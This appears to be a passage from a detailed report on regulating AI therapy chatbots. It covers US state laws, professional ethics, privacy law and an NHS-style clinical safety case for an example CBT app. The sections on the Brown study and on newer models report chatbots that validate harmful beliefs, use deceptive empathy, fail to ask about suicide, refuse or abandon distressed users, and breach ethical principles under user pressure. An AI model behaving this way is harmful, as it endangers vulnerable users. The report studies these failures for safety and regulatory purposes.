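- **Suicidal statements.** The operator may not run the chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
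- **Disclosure.** The chatbot must reveal that it is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.
- **Minors.** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
- **Reporting.** From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.
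- **Private lawsuits.** Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for damages, an order to stop the violation, and legal fees.

Rhode Island adopted New York's approach for 2027 and added a requirement for annual reports to its attorney general. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), Rhode Island's required protocol must also address physical harm to other people.

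Counting referrals is a weak way to monitor safety. A chatbot that misses every indirect sign of suicidal thinking will make few referrals, and so will one whose users are mostly well. A regulator would need to know how many crises the chatbot missed, which an operator can estimate only by having people review a sample of conversations. Operators might also meet the referral duty by showing a phone number and ending the chat, which Saltz and Leibowicz warn against.

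### The example app in four states

Claiming that the app "treats depression" would make it unlawful in Illinois, because no licensed professional conducts the sessions. FDA authorisation would not make it lawful under the state act. If the claim were "supports wellbeing", the maker could argue that the app is exempt as self-help material, but that exemption seems intended for books and worksheets, and this app answers each user personally. A cautious maker would not launch there without advice from an Illinois lawyer.

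Whether Nevada's law applies would probably depend mainly on how the maker built the app. Instructions telling the model to guide users through CBT look like evidence that the app was "specifically programmed" to provide care. But the maker has a better argument than in Illinois, because Nevada's definition of professional care concerns mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders. An app that treats depression would fall within that definition, but one limited in practice to sub-clinical low mood might not.

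Utah would allow all three versions of the claim, subject to federal device law. The app generates its own replies and holds therapy-like conversations, so the maker should assume it counts as a mental health chatbot even under the wellbeing claim. The maker would need to provide the AI disclosures and have a suitable contract with the language model's supplier. Filing a safety policy would also be sensible.

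California has no general ban on AI therapy, but a therapy app could count as a companion chatbot under SB 243, even if its maker never intended one, if it remembers users and opens conversations with personal questions, such as whether a man's neighbours are still signalling to each other. If SB 243 applies, the maker must publish a suicide protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law doesn't specify whether a message such as "everyone would be better off without me" expresses suicidal thoughts, so it is safer to assume that it does. Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI products from using terms that imply a health care licence.

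### Enforcement and the federal government

Lopopolo's July 2026 survey reports no penalty under the Illinois or Nevada act. The cases it describes rely on older laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. Companies therefore face some legal risk even in states without a law on AI therapy.

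The Illinois ban made at least one chatbot unavailable in the state before any fine was reported. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that people who downloaded the chatbot Ash in Illinois saw a message blaming the law for its unavailability and urging them to write to their legislators.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have frozen enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those protecting children. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies still have to comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

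Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another federal proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. In late July 2026, Lopopolo still wrote of "waiting on Congress".

Existing federal device law overrides some state requirements for devices, so it might also help a company that had FDA authorisation. Courts have applied this override mainly to devices that went through premarket approval, and it is uncertain whether a company could rely on it to offer a chatbot authorised through De Novo in Illinois.

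### Whether bans protect people

Supporters of bans want someone to be answerable for therapy. A state can discipline a therapist or revoke a licence, but it has no equivalent power over a language model. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for that state's law, argues in *AI regulation in Nevada* that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Its members have a professional interest in the outcome, but published cases of harm give the concern some basis. Senator Judy Amabile, quoted by the Colorado House Democrats, pointed to lawsuits over deaths. In a Rhode Island General Assembly release, the head of a family service in the state focused on young people in the justice and child welfare systems, whose care depends on trust, clinical judgment and work with the family.

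The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state's law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Companies still have to show that the treatment is safe and effective, but there is a shortage of human therapists. Jefferson Moss, who sponsored Utah's bill, saw the shortage as a reason to regulate chatbots instead of banning them. According to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*, he found the idea of a "therapist in your pocket" exciting but worried about sensitive data, advertising and deception.

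The word "improve" in the Illinois act's definition of therapy could cover a talking journal, which most people would not call therapy. The act's list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, perhaps to avoid restricting how they use AI. Read literally, the act would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy in the state, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. The act has no research exemption, though a later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create one. Without an exemption, a company would struggle to run trials in Illinois that could show whether its product is safe.

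Bans also tend not to cover the chatbots that most people use. The sponsor of Maine's law wanted to make sure that chatbots such as ChatGPT could not replace live therapists, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. But the law restricts offering therapy, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy. Someone in Maine who can't download a CBT app can still describe a panic attack to ChatGPT. Nobody has measured how many people switch in this way, or whether they come to more harm. If many do switch, a ban could move them from a product that a therapist helped design to one that its maker never intended for therapy.

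For suicide risk, the duties in the companion laws look more useful than a ban because they depend more on what a chatbot does than on whether its maker calls it therapy. They could still fail to cover a general-purpose chatbot if its maker successfully argues that it isn't a companion. A state could cover such chatbots by applying the crisis duty to any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with the public, whether or not the state also reserves the word "therapy" for licensed people.

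## Professional ethics, consent and confidentiality

A licensed therapist owes duties to each client. When a chatbot replies in a therapist's place, its maker owes weaker versions of some of those duties, and no one owes the others.

| Duty | What a therapist does | Who carries it when the example app replies |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Treats only problems within their training, and keeps the training current | The maker, who decides what is good enough |
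| Informed consent | Explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and checks that the client understands | The maker, through sign-up screens that many users skip |
| Confidentiality | Keeps what the client says private, with a few legal exceptions | The maker and the model's supplier, under privacy law and their own promises |
| Boundaries | Avoids friendships, romances and business deals with clients | The maker, through the app's tone and memory |
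| Risk assessment | Asks about suicide and judges the urgency | The software attempts it, but no person makes the judgement |
| Referral | Finds suitable care for problems beyond their competence | Mostly the user, who has to act on a suggestion |
| Continuity of care | Arranges cover and does not drop a client in need | Nobody, unless the maker plans for closures and model changes |

If a woman who had missed a deadline told her therapist that everyone would be better off without her, the therapist would have to decide whether she was safe, and might later have to justify that decision to a licensing board. If she told a chatbot instead, the company that made it might have to answer for its design, but nobody there would have judged whether she was safe.

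If a clinician uses a chatbot as part of treatment, the duties stay with the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a report for a division of the American Psychological Association, holds that final responsibility remains with the qualified professional, whatever informed the decision. When a client uses a chatbot privately, the therapist is not responsible for its replies, but can hardly assess the client's risk without knowing about them.

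### Codes that bind and guidance that advises

Professional codes bind the members of the bodies that issue them, and many US licensing boards also apply these codes through their own rules. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's revised code (AAMFT, 2026), in force since 1 January 2026, separates enforceable standards from aspirational values. Not knowing a standard is no defence, and the association completes an investigation even if the member resigns. The code does not bind chatbot companies, but a member who works for one must tell the company if its demands conflict with the code and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict.

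The American Psychological Association (APA) binds its members to its 2017 Ethics Code. A revision was still in draft in August 2026, according to the APA convention programme *Ethics Committee Presents*. Counsellors have the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014), which predates LLM chatbots. The ACA planned to publish a new version in autumn 2026. It intends to cover AI in separate guidelines that it can update faster, according to *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* by NBCC, the US certification board for counsellors.

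The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) is official policy, but psychiatrists' enforceable duties come from medical ethics codes and licensing law. Competence may currently be the hardest of these duties to meet. In the association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

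In the United Kingdom, the strongest rules come from statutory regulators. The Health and Care Professions Council's standards bind practitioner psychologists, and the General Medical Council's bind psychiatrists. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy enforces its *Ethical Framework* only against its members. Anyone in Britain may call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist without joining it, so even a human therapist may not be accountable to any professional body. Registered practitioners have the same general duties of competence, consent and confidentiality whichever tool they use.

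Health advisories and working-group reports are not binding, though a board or court could still treat them as evidence of good practice. Cooper and colleagues state that their report is neither association policy nor a practice guideline.

### The advisory of November 2025

The most detailed professional guidance on these products is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). It covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps, but not regulated digital treatments or tools for clinicians. It mainly advises people not to use these products in place of a qualified professional, though they may be suitable alongside continuing therapy. It acknowledges early evidence that some purpose-built products reduce self-reported stress, depression and anxiety, but does not extend this conclusion to general-purpose chatbots.

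The other recommendations are to prevent unhealthy dependence, protect privacy, stop misrepresentation and bias, add safeguards for vulnerable groups, teach people how AI works, fund rigorous research, and keep repairing human services. For developers, the advisory recommends independent audits before release and ongoing human review of a representative sample of conversations.

Two of these recommendations conflict with other duties. The advisory recommends that developers limit a chatbot's memory so that users do not imagine a continuous relationship, but a chatbot with no record of a user's suicide attempt last month cannot take it into account. A developer could keep a short safety record and drop the personal details that make the chatbot seem like a friend, although that record would be among the most sensitive data the company holds. Human review creates a similar conflict, because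 someone has to read conversations that users may have thought were private.

### What the Brown study found

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), from Brown University, is the study that most directly compares chatbots with professional codes. The researchers followed seven trained peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024. The counsellors wrote prompts telling models to provide CBT, tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions, and discussed the results in 60 group meetings. They used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, which have all since been replaced by newer models.

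Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers took public transcripts of sessions between clients and human counsellors, cut each one after something the client had said, and had a model write the next reply. From the group discussions and the psychologists' assessments they derived 15 kinds of violation under five themes:

- **Poor fit to the person.** The model applied CBT rigidly and dismissed the client's experience and culture.
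- **Poor collaboration.** It lectured, imposed solutions, validated unhealthy beliefs, or wrongly suggested that clients were causing their own problems.
- **Deceptive empathy.** It used phrases such as "I understand" and posed as a companion.
- **Unfair discrimination.** It showed gender, cultural or religious bias.
- **Poor safety and crisis management.** It handled crises badly, failed to recognise its limits, or abandoned the client. The researchers also include the disadvantage to users who know too little to correct it.

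In one session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model repeated the feeling and called it a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists thought this reinforced her belief. The model also didn't ask about suicide, which it should do when a client mentions being a burden.

In another case, the chatbot apologized to a lonely and depressed client and suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted. One psychologist called this abandonment, and wanted the chatbot to give a crisis number and explain its limits compassionately. The call for compassion is hard to reconcile with the study's theme of deceptive empathy, which counts any self-referential empathy as deceptive. A reply such as "that sounds very lonely" might be compassionate without being deceptive, because it responds to the feeling without claiming to share it.

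The study shows that these failures occurred, but not how often. For the 110 sessions, the researchers analysed the counsellors' discussions, not the conversations. In the simulated sessions, the client could not react to the model's reply. The evidence for some categories is thin. One counsellor reported that messages about female perpetrators triggered warnings when similar messages about men did not, but the platform's filter may have been the cause. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that their material came from one CBT platform, the psychologists all worked in one country, and they did not test models with extra training for therapy.

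The study also includes no comparison with human therapists, who lecture, misread cultures and miss risk too. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, did compare models with human peer counsellors and raised the same concerns about excessive agreement and models that carried on when a user needed more specialised help.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do much better under ordinary conditions, but many still breach professional principles when a user keeps pressing them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested nine models in Chinese against 106 principles from China's laws and professional codes. A simulated user made a request that invited a breach, then kept pressing for up to 15 turns, using software that looked ahead to choose the tactic most likely to work. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine, breached a principle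 in 7% of first replies and at some point in 31% of conversations. Two models specialised for mental health did worse than most, with breaches in 78% and 94% of conversations.

These figures depend heavily on how much pressure the test applies. One model, Qwen3-32B, failed in 56% of conversations when the software searched for the best tactic but in 31% when it chose tactics at random. The figures also depend on an AI judge, which agreed with human experts 87% of the time. Even so, the results suggest that a maker should not claim ethical compliance based on first replies.

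Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, reported more encouraging results with simulated patients who were not trying to provoke a breach. Across 125 configurations of 33 models, the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, and the best configurations from each provider also scored near the maximum on respecting autonomy and boundaries. The average for exploring risk was only 79.9, with scores ranging from 22 to 93. Most current models therefore seem able to behave as a professional should, but some still ask too little about danger.

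Abandonment has also become less common. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the models almost never refused to engage, but Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused in 21% to 28% of cases. Instructions written with clinicians' help reduced both refusals and risky replies. Suppressing refusals directly did not reliably make the replies safer, so a maker cannot meet the duty of care just by preventing refusals.

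Ethics codes written for psychologists are still useful as a specification for chatbots, because they describe what clients need from anyone in that role.

### Informed consent

Ticking a box to accept a chatbot's terms does not show that someone understands the treatment. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) argues that people should know what service they will receive and the model's role in it. It adds that clients who decline the AI should not lose access to care. That condition offers little protection to someone whose only alternative is an 18-month waiting list.

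For the example app, a useful consent screen would say in plain words that a computer writes the replies, that no clinician reads them as they arrive, and that the app may miss signs of danger. It would explain what happens if the user mentions suicide, including whether anyone will contact them. It would also say who stores the messages, whether staff may read them or use them to train a model, and how to delete them.

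A therapist discusses consent again when the treatment changes. A chatbot app could do the same when its maker replaces the model or starts saving notes about users. Consent also depends on the user's state of mind. Someone who signed up while well may open the app during a manic episode. A therapist would then reconsider whether that person could still consent, which a sign-up screen cannot do.

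### When US health-privacy law applies

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most health care providers that bill electronically, and their *business associates*, meaning companies that handle patient information for them. Whether HIPAA protects a user's message about suicide can therefore depend on who holds the app's data.

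HIPAA does not normally apply when someone downloads the example app on their own. If a HIPAA-covered clinic hires the app's maker to provide it to patients, the maker becomes a business associate and must sign an agreement to protect the data. If a therapist only recommends the app and the client downloads it, HIPAA covers the therapist's notes but usually not the client's chats with the app.

Therapists can also put confidentiality at risk by pasting session notes into a general-purpose chatbot. Cooper and colleagues warn that many such services disclaim HIPAA compliance. Removing the client's name may not be enough, because the details that make a case worth discussing often identify the person. For the same reason, users talking about their own lives will find it hard to follow the advisory's suggestion to leave out identifying details.

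Some states protect some of the health data that HIPAA does not cover. California treats many mental-health apps as health care providers under its medical-privacy law, Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health data, and Utah limits the sale of chatbot users' data.

### Whether a court can obtain the chats

Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information, while *privilege* is a right to keep it out of court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal cases for confidential communications between patients and licensed psychotherapists, including social workers. A chatbot has no licence, so a user who talks to one without a therapist involved probably has no such privilege. In a divorce or employment case, opposing lawyers could seek the chats from the company or the user's phone. It is less certain whether privilege covers an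 AI session that a licensed therapist supervises.

Deleting a chat does not always remove it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The users had no part in the case. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

The legal difference between confiding in a therapist and confiding in a chatbot is smaller in England, where therapists have no general legal privilege and a court can order them to disclose their notes. A therapist can still object on a client's behalf and will usually tell the client about the request, but an app's user can't be sure that the company will do the same.

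### Health data in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK version derived from it, protect health data whoever holds it. To use this data, an organisation needs an ordinary legal basis and must also meet a special condition. One such condition covers health care, but it requires a professional or someone else with a duty of secrecy to be responsible for the data. The example app has no clinician in that role, so its maker would probably need users' *explicit consent*, which they must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Consent to the use of data does not replace consent to treatment.

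The maker would also almost certainly have to assess the privacy risks in advance, and users could ask for copies of their data or ask to have it deleted. These rules are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because users may disclose health data that nobody requested, for example by asking for a recipe and then mentioning that depression has taken away their appetite.

Regulators have enforced these laws against companion chatbot companies. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no adequate age checks.

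### What the Federal Trade Commission cases established

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices even where HIPAA does not apply. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising privacy and then sharing users' email addresses and answers to health questions with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. It also objected to a website seal that implied HIPAA compliance. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order barred it from sharing health data for advertising.

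In 2024 the telehealth company Cerebral, which offered mental health treatment, agreed to pay more than $7 million. The FTC alleged that the company had passed on information about nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools on its website and apps. The order restricted Cerebral's use of health information for most advertising.

These cases show that the FTC may treat even an email address as health information if it reveals that someone sought therapy. The agency also treated BetterHelp's sharing of health data without clear consent as unfair in itself, so a company could still face FTC action even if it made no promise about privacy. But both cases ended in settlements and set no binding precedent. They also concerned advertising, and did not establish what consent a company needs before it trains a model on users' conversations.

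### A clinician's checklist

Clinicians can expect chatbot use to come up with patients. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists, 39% of whom had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said patients used the chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% reported some dependency. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part, and the percentages are of psychologists, not of patients.

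The following list combines the advisory's recommendations with the privacy and safety problems above. Before recommending a chatbot:

1. Check that local law allows the planned use, since some US states restrict how therapists use AI.
2. Find out what the maker says the product is for, which model it uses, and whether anyone has tested it with people like this client.
3. Read the privacy policy. If the clinic is supplying the product, obtain a business associate agreement where HIPAA requires one.
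4. Try the product with an invented, indirect sign of suicidal thinking, and see whether it asks a direct question and offers human help.
5. Consider the client's history of psychosis, mania, self-harm, eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and substance use, and how isolated they are.
6. Agree on a narrow purpose, a limit on use and a crisis plan that does not depend on the app. Record the client's consent and set a date to review it.

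When a client already uses one:

1. Ask every client, in a neutral tone. Many users tell nobody, and a client who expects disapproval may hide it.
2. Ask what they use it for, how often and at what hours, and whether it has replaced sleep or other people.
3. Ask what it has said about diagnosis, medication or the treatment plan, and offer to look at a conversation together.
4. Listen for repeated reassurance, growing suspicion, or a belief that the chatbot is conscious or has chosen them. Reassess risk promptly if any of these comes with poor sleep or withdrawal.
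5. Suggest safer uses. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists organising thoughts and preparing for appointments. A client with social anxiety could rehearse an introduction, as long as they then try it with a person.
6. Explain that the chats may lack the legal protection of therapy, and show the client where to find the privacy and deletion settings.
7. Ask again at later sessions, because both the client's use and the product may change.

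## Building a clinical safety case

A clinical safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. Unlike a therapist, who judges one client at a time, a chatbot's maker decides in advance how the product should treat everyone, and explains those decisions in the safety case.

The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and Britain's railways, petrochemical plants and armed forces later adopted them, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol. The protocol contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, which treat a technology as safe if its maker followed certain technical standards. A safety case requires the maker to show that it understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough.

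### The standards that require one

England has two NHS standards on clinical risk. DCB0129 is for companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 is for organisations that deploy and use them, such as NHS trusts (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 2026). The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018.

Both standards require a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, to oversee the work. The main documents are the hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, ratings and controls, and the *clinical safety case report*, which sets out the argument for the product's safety. The maker gives this report to the organisation deploying the product, which then assesses local risks, such as having no staff available to answer alerts at night.

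*Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) shows how one deploying organisation, the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys mental health trust (TEWV), applies DCB0160. The trust does not give safety officers delivery targets that could conflict with their advice, and it holds senior managers accountable for patient safety. This separation would be harder for a start-up, because the clinician who signs the safety case may also own shares or have promised investors a launch date.

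Medical device makers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks throughout a product's life. ISO 13485 sets requirements for the quality system a maker uses to design, produce and maintain its devices. IEC 62304 covers how a maker develops and maintains device software, including how it controls versions and fixes faults.

None of these standards is specific to mental health, but the British Standards Institution (BSI) is preparing one that is, with sponsorship from the MHRA. BSI's *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026) will give recommendations for clinical studies of digital mental health technologies, before release and shortly after. It will cover control groups, choice of participants, measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement, and length of follow-up. The public consultation closed on 29 June 2026, and the MHRA expects publication in early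 2027, despite the year in the title. Better studies would give makers stronger evidence for their hazard ratings, though PAS 709 won't cover how to rate a hazard.

### Why ISO 14971 does not replace DCB0129

*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guide for health and care organisations in England, explains what DCB0129 adds for a maker that has already followed ISO 14971. DCB0129 requires a clinical safety officer, while ISO 14971 requires only suitable clinical expertise. ISO 14971 also lets the maker keep its risk file private, provided it discloses the remaining risks in the instructions, manual or label. Under DCB0129, the deploying organisation receives the full safety case report, including any controls that the maker expects it to carry out.

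Suppose the maker of the example app sells it to a clinic and assumes that someone there will phone a user after an alert. From a label, the clinic might learn only that the app can miss a crisis. The safety case report would list the call as one of the clinic's tasks, and the clinic would have to establish in its own DCB0160 assessment who makes the call on a Sunday.

ISO 14971 covers risks to anyone, while DCB0129 covers only risks to patients. A maker can use one hazard analysis for both standards if the analysis covers everything each one requires.

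It is less clear when DCB0129 applies to a chatbot. The first question in NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* is whether any of the product's development or deployment is publicly funded for use in England. Apps that people buy themselves often have no such funding. The AI and Digital Regulations Service says the standards do not cover standalone device software outside a health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. However, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) records a decision to extend DCB0160 to medical devices. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, also recommends both standards for all digital products that support care, except software built into physical devices.

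Most makers will have to produce a clinical safety case because NHS buyers routinely check for DCB0129 documents. If people download the app themselves, there is no deploying organisation to take over any controls, so the maker has to carry out all of them.

### The procedure, from intended use to sign-off

The maker first describes what the product is for, who will use it and in what circumstances. The description should include foreseeable but unintended uses, such as people in crisis using the example app with no clinician watching.

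Next, a group that includes clinicians and engineers looks for hazards. TEWV's procedure includes a structured "what if" technique for this. The group might ask what happens if a user mentions suicide halfway through an exercise, writes in a second language, or opens the app when the model is unavailable. People who have used mental health services should take part, because they know what they would not tell a chatbot.

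A hazard usually has several causes, and each may need its own control. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* for a system that passes triage information between NHS services lists inappropriate triage as a hazard. The listed causes include software that misreads the patient's complaint, a test version that reaches live use, and an ambiguous question, such as "how much does it hurt?" when the patient has both a headache and leg pain.

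The team then rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. NHS Digital's report uses this matrix, which also appears in NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: very possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
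| Low: usually will not occur | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Severity depends partly on how many patients are affected. One death is rated Major, and several are rated Catastrophic. Severe psychological trauma is Considerable for one patient and Major for several. A minor psychological upset to one patient is Minor. These categories suit injuries and sudden events better than slow harms, so a team may struggle to rate the harm to a user who gradually stops seeing friends.

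The team then adds controls, which ISO 14971 ranks with safer design first, protective measures second and warnings last. NHS Digital classes each control as design, test or process and names who is responsible for it. This stops a maker from listing a control that nobody has agreed to carry out.

The team then rates the hazard again with the controls in place and decides whether the remaining, or *residual*, risk is acceptable. A rating of 1 needs no further action, and a 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. NHS guidance on implementing the *111 Referral Standard* recommends aiming for 2 or better. TEWV may, in exceptional cases, accept a high or very high risk if the clinical benefits justify it.

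A second risk rating is only as reliable as the controls it depends on. NHS Digital lowered its rating for inappropriate triage to 2 by judging it very unlikely, although it had not tested anything yet and many of the controls were tasks for suppliers or health services. Its safety officer signed off the specification only for building and piloting products, and insisted that suppliers do their own safety work. A chatbot's safety officer can limit a sign-off in the same way, for example to one model version, one language or a supervised pilot.

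The maker has to review the safety case whenever the product, its users or its setting changes, and after any incident. TEWV's procedure also covers decommissioning, which matters when users have become attached to a chatbot.

### A worked entry for the example app

The entry below covers the woman who missed a deadline. It describes the app before its maker adds any specific protection.

| Field | Entry |
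|---|---|
| Hazard | The app does not recognise an indirect statement of suicidal intent |
| Example | A user writes in an exercise that everyone would be better off without her. The app helps her argue against the thought but never asks about suicide |
| Possible harm | She does not reach help, and dies by suicide |
| Causes | The CBT instructions make the message look like exercise material; the app checks messages one at a time; the user's phrasing is unusual; the app does not know about past attempts |
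| Initial rating | Major severity, High likelihood: 4, unacceptable |
| Residual rating | Major severity, Medium likelihood: 3, undesirable |
| Decision | No sign-off until the maker adds a clinician on call or shows that this is impractical |
| Next review | Before any change of model or instructions, and after any related incident |

The severity is Major because each missed statement endangers one person. The likelihood is harder to rate because the scale could be applied per message, per user or per year. Very few missed messages would lead to a death, so a maker that counted per message could choose Very low and start with a rating of 2.

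The likelihood in this entry is the chance of at least one death in a year, across all users, after the app misses an indirect statement about suicidal thoughts. In England and Wales, about 11 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. A maker with 100,000 weekly users should expect roughly that many deaths among them even if their risk is only average, and they are probably more unwell than average. Nobody knows how many of those people would first make an indirect statement in the app, or whether a better reply would save them, so a rating of High is cautious but defensible.

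The maker then adds six controls. The third column separates published support from the evidence that the maker has to produce itself.

| Control | Type | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide when a user writes about being a burden or not belonging, before continuing the exercise | Design | Saltz and Leibowicz describe these signs. The maker needs its own tests on indirect statements that clinicians have labelled |
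| Check the whole conversation as well as each message | Design | Belli and colleagues observe that users may disclose suicidal thoughts in passing. The maker needs tests on long conversations |
| Show a button for human help on every screen | Design | FDA's advisers suggested one. The maker needs trials showing that people with low mood can find it and that it connects |
| Have clinicians review random conversations, including ones the app did not flag | Process | The American Psychological Association recommends human review. The results would show how often the app misses a sign |
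| Repeat all safety tests before changing the model or the instructions | Test | Dated results for the version in use |
| Warn users at sign-up that the app may miss signs of danger | Information | None that it prevents harm, so the rating gives it no credit |

Published research supports using each control, but doesn't show how well it works in this app. Vowels and colleagues found that models differ widely in how well they explore risk, so the maker cannot rely on another product's results. The residual risk rating is provisional until the maker has results for its own app.

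The help button matters because it works even if the model misreads the message, but the user has to be willing to press it. Reviewing a random sample of conversations usually comes too late to help the person concerned, but it is the only control here that measures how much the model misses in real use.

If the tests go well, Medium is a reasonable likelihood. Further work might reduce the likelihood to Low, but the risk rating would still be 3. For a hazard that can kill one person, the rating drops to 2 only if the likelihood is Very low, meaning negligible, and a maker with this many unwell users could hardly claim that.

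The safety officer therefore has to decide whether reducing the risk further is impractical. Limbic's clinicians already receive safety alerts in real time, so this maker would struggle to argue that nobody can provide such cover. It could argue that covering 100,000 users would cost so much that the app would close, leaving people to use a general-purpose chatbot instead. That argument is worth considering, but the maker would need to support it with figures.

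A stricter assessor could object that over a year the app might miss statements from several people who die, which would make the severity Catastrophic. With the same likelihoods, the rating would be 5 before the controls and 4 after them, and the maker could not release the app. The matrix does not specify which way to count deaths, so the entry should record the choice and the reason for it.

### Where the method strains with language models

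Conventional software usually repeats a fault under the same conditions, so an engineer can find it, fix it and confirm the fix. An LLM may answer the same message well once and badly the next time, or handle one phrasing but not another with the same meaning. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patients' records. The model answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, but in 38 of 1,664 cases it got one wording right and an equivalent wording wrong. Looking up facts in a record is a different task from conversation, and the model is old, but a chatbot could have the same problem when a user says she feels like a burden in words the maker never tested.

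The evidence for a control should be a failure rate rather than a pass-or-fail result. The maker can write many versions of each statement the app should detect, send each version repeatedly and report how often the app misses it. Even 20 correct replies in a row to one message are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

Adding a second check helps less than it seems to if it misses the same statements as the first. Two checks that each miss one statement in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their errors are independent, which is probably not the case if both run on the same underlying model.

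A maker also cannot look up the likelihood of most of these harms, and research on other medical uses of LLMs offers little help. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* reviewed studies of models that summarise medical text and found that only six (20%) analysed the models' failures and only one examined risks to patient safety.

When the data are this poor, the matrix can make a guess look like a measurement. A maker can reduce this risk by defining each likelihood word with a number and a time period, recording a range where it is unsure, and stating which finding would change the rating. It should use the worse rating until it has that finding. For an LLM, these notes are probably more useful to a safety officer than the score.

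A supplier's change to the underlying model may also invalidate earlier tests. TEWV's procedure has separate provisions for third-party components and supplier changes, but a trust can assess a change only if it knows about it. The chatbot's maker should therefore get a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before the supplier withdraws that version. It can also run a small set of test messages every day to detect unannounced changes.

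A model change needs its own entry in the hazard log, because it could make the app miss indirect statements from every user at once. Several people could die, so the severity is Catastrophic and the risk rating is at least 3 on the matrix, however unlikely the failure. Most controls in a hazard log reduce likelihood, but releasing the new model to a few hundred users first can also reduce severity, because a bad version then reaches fewer people before someone notices.

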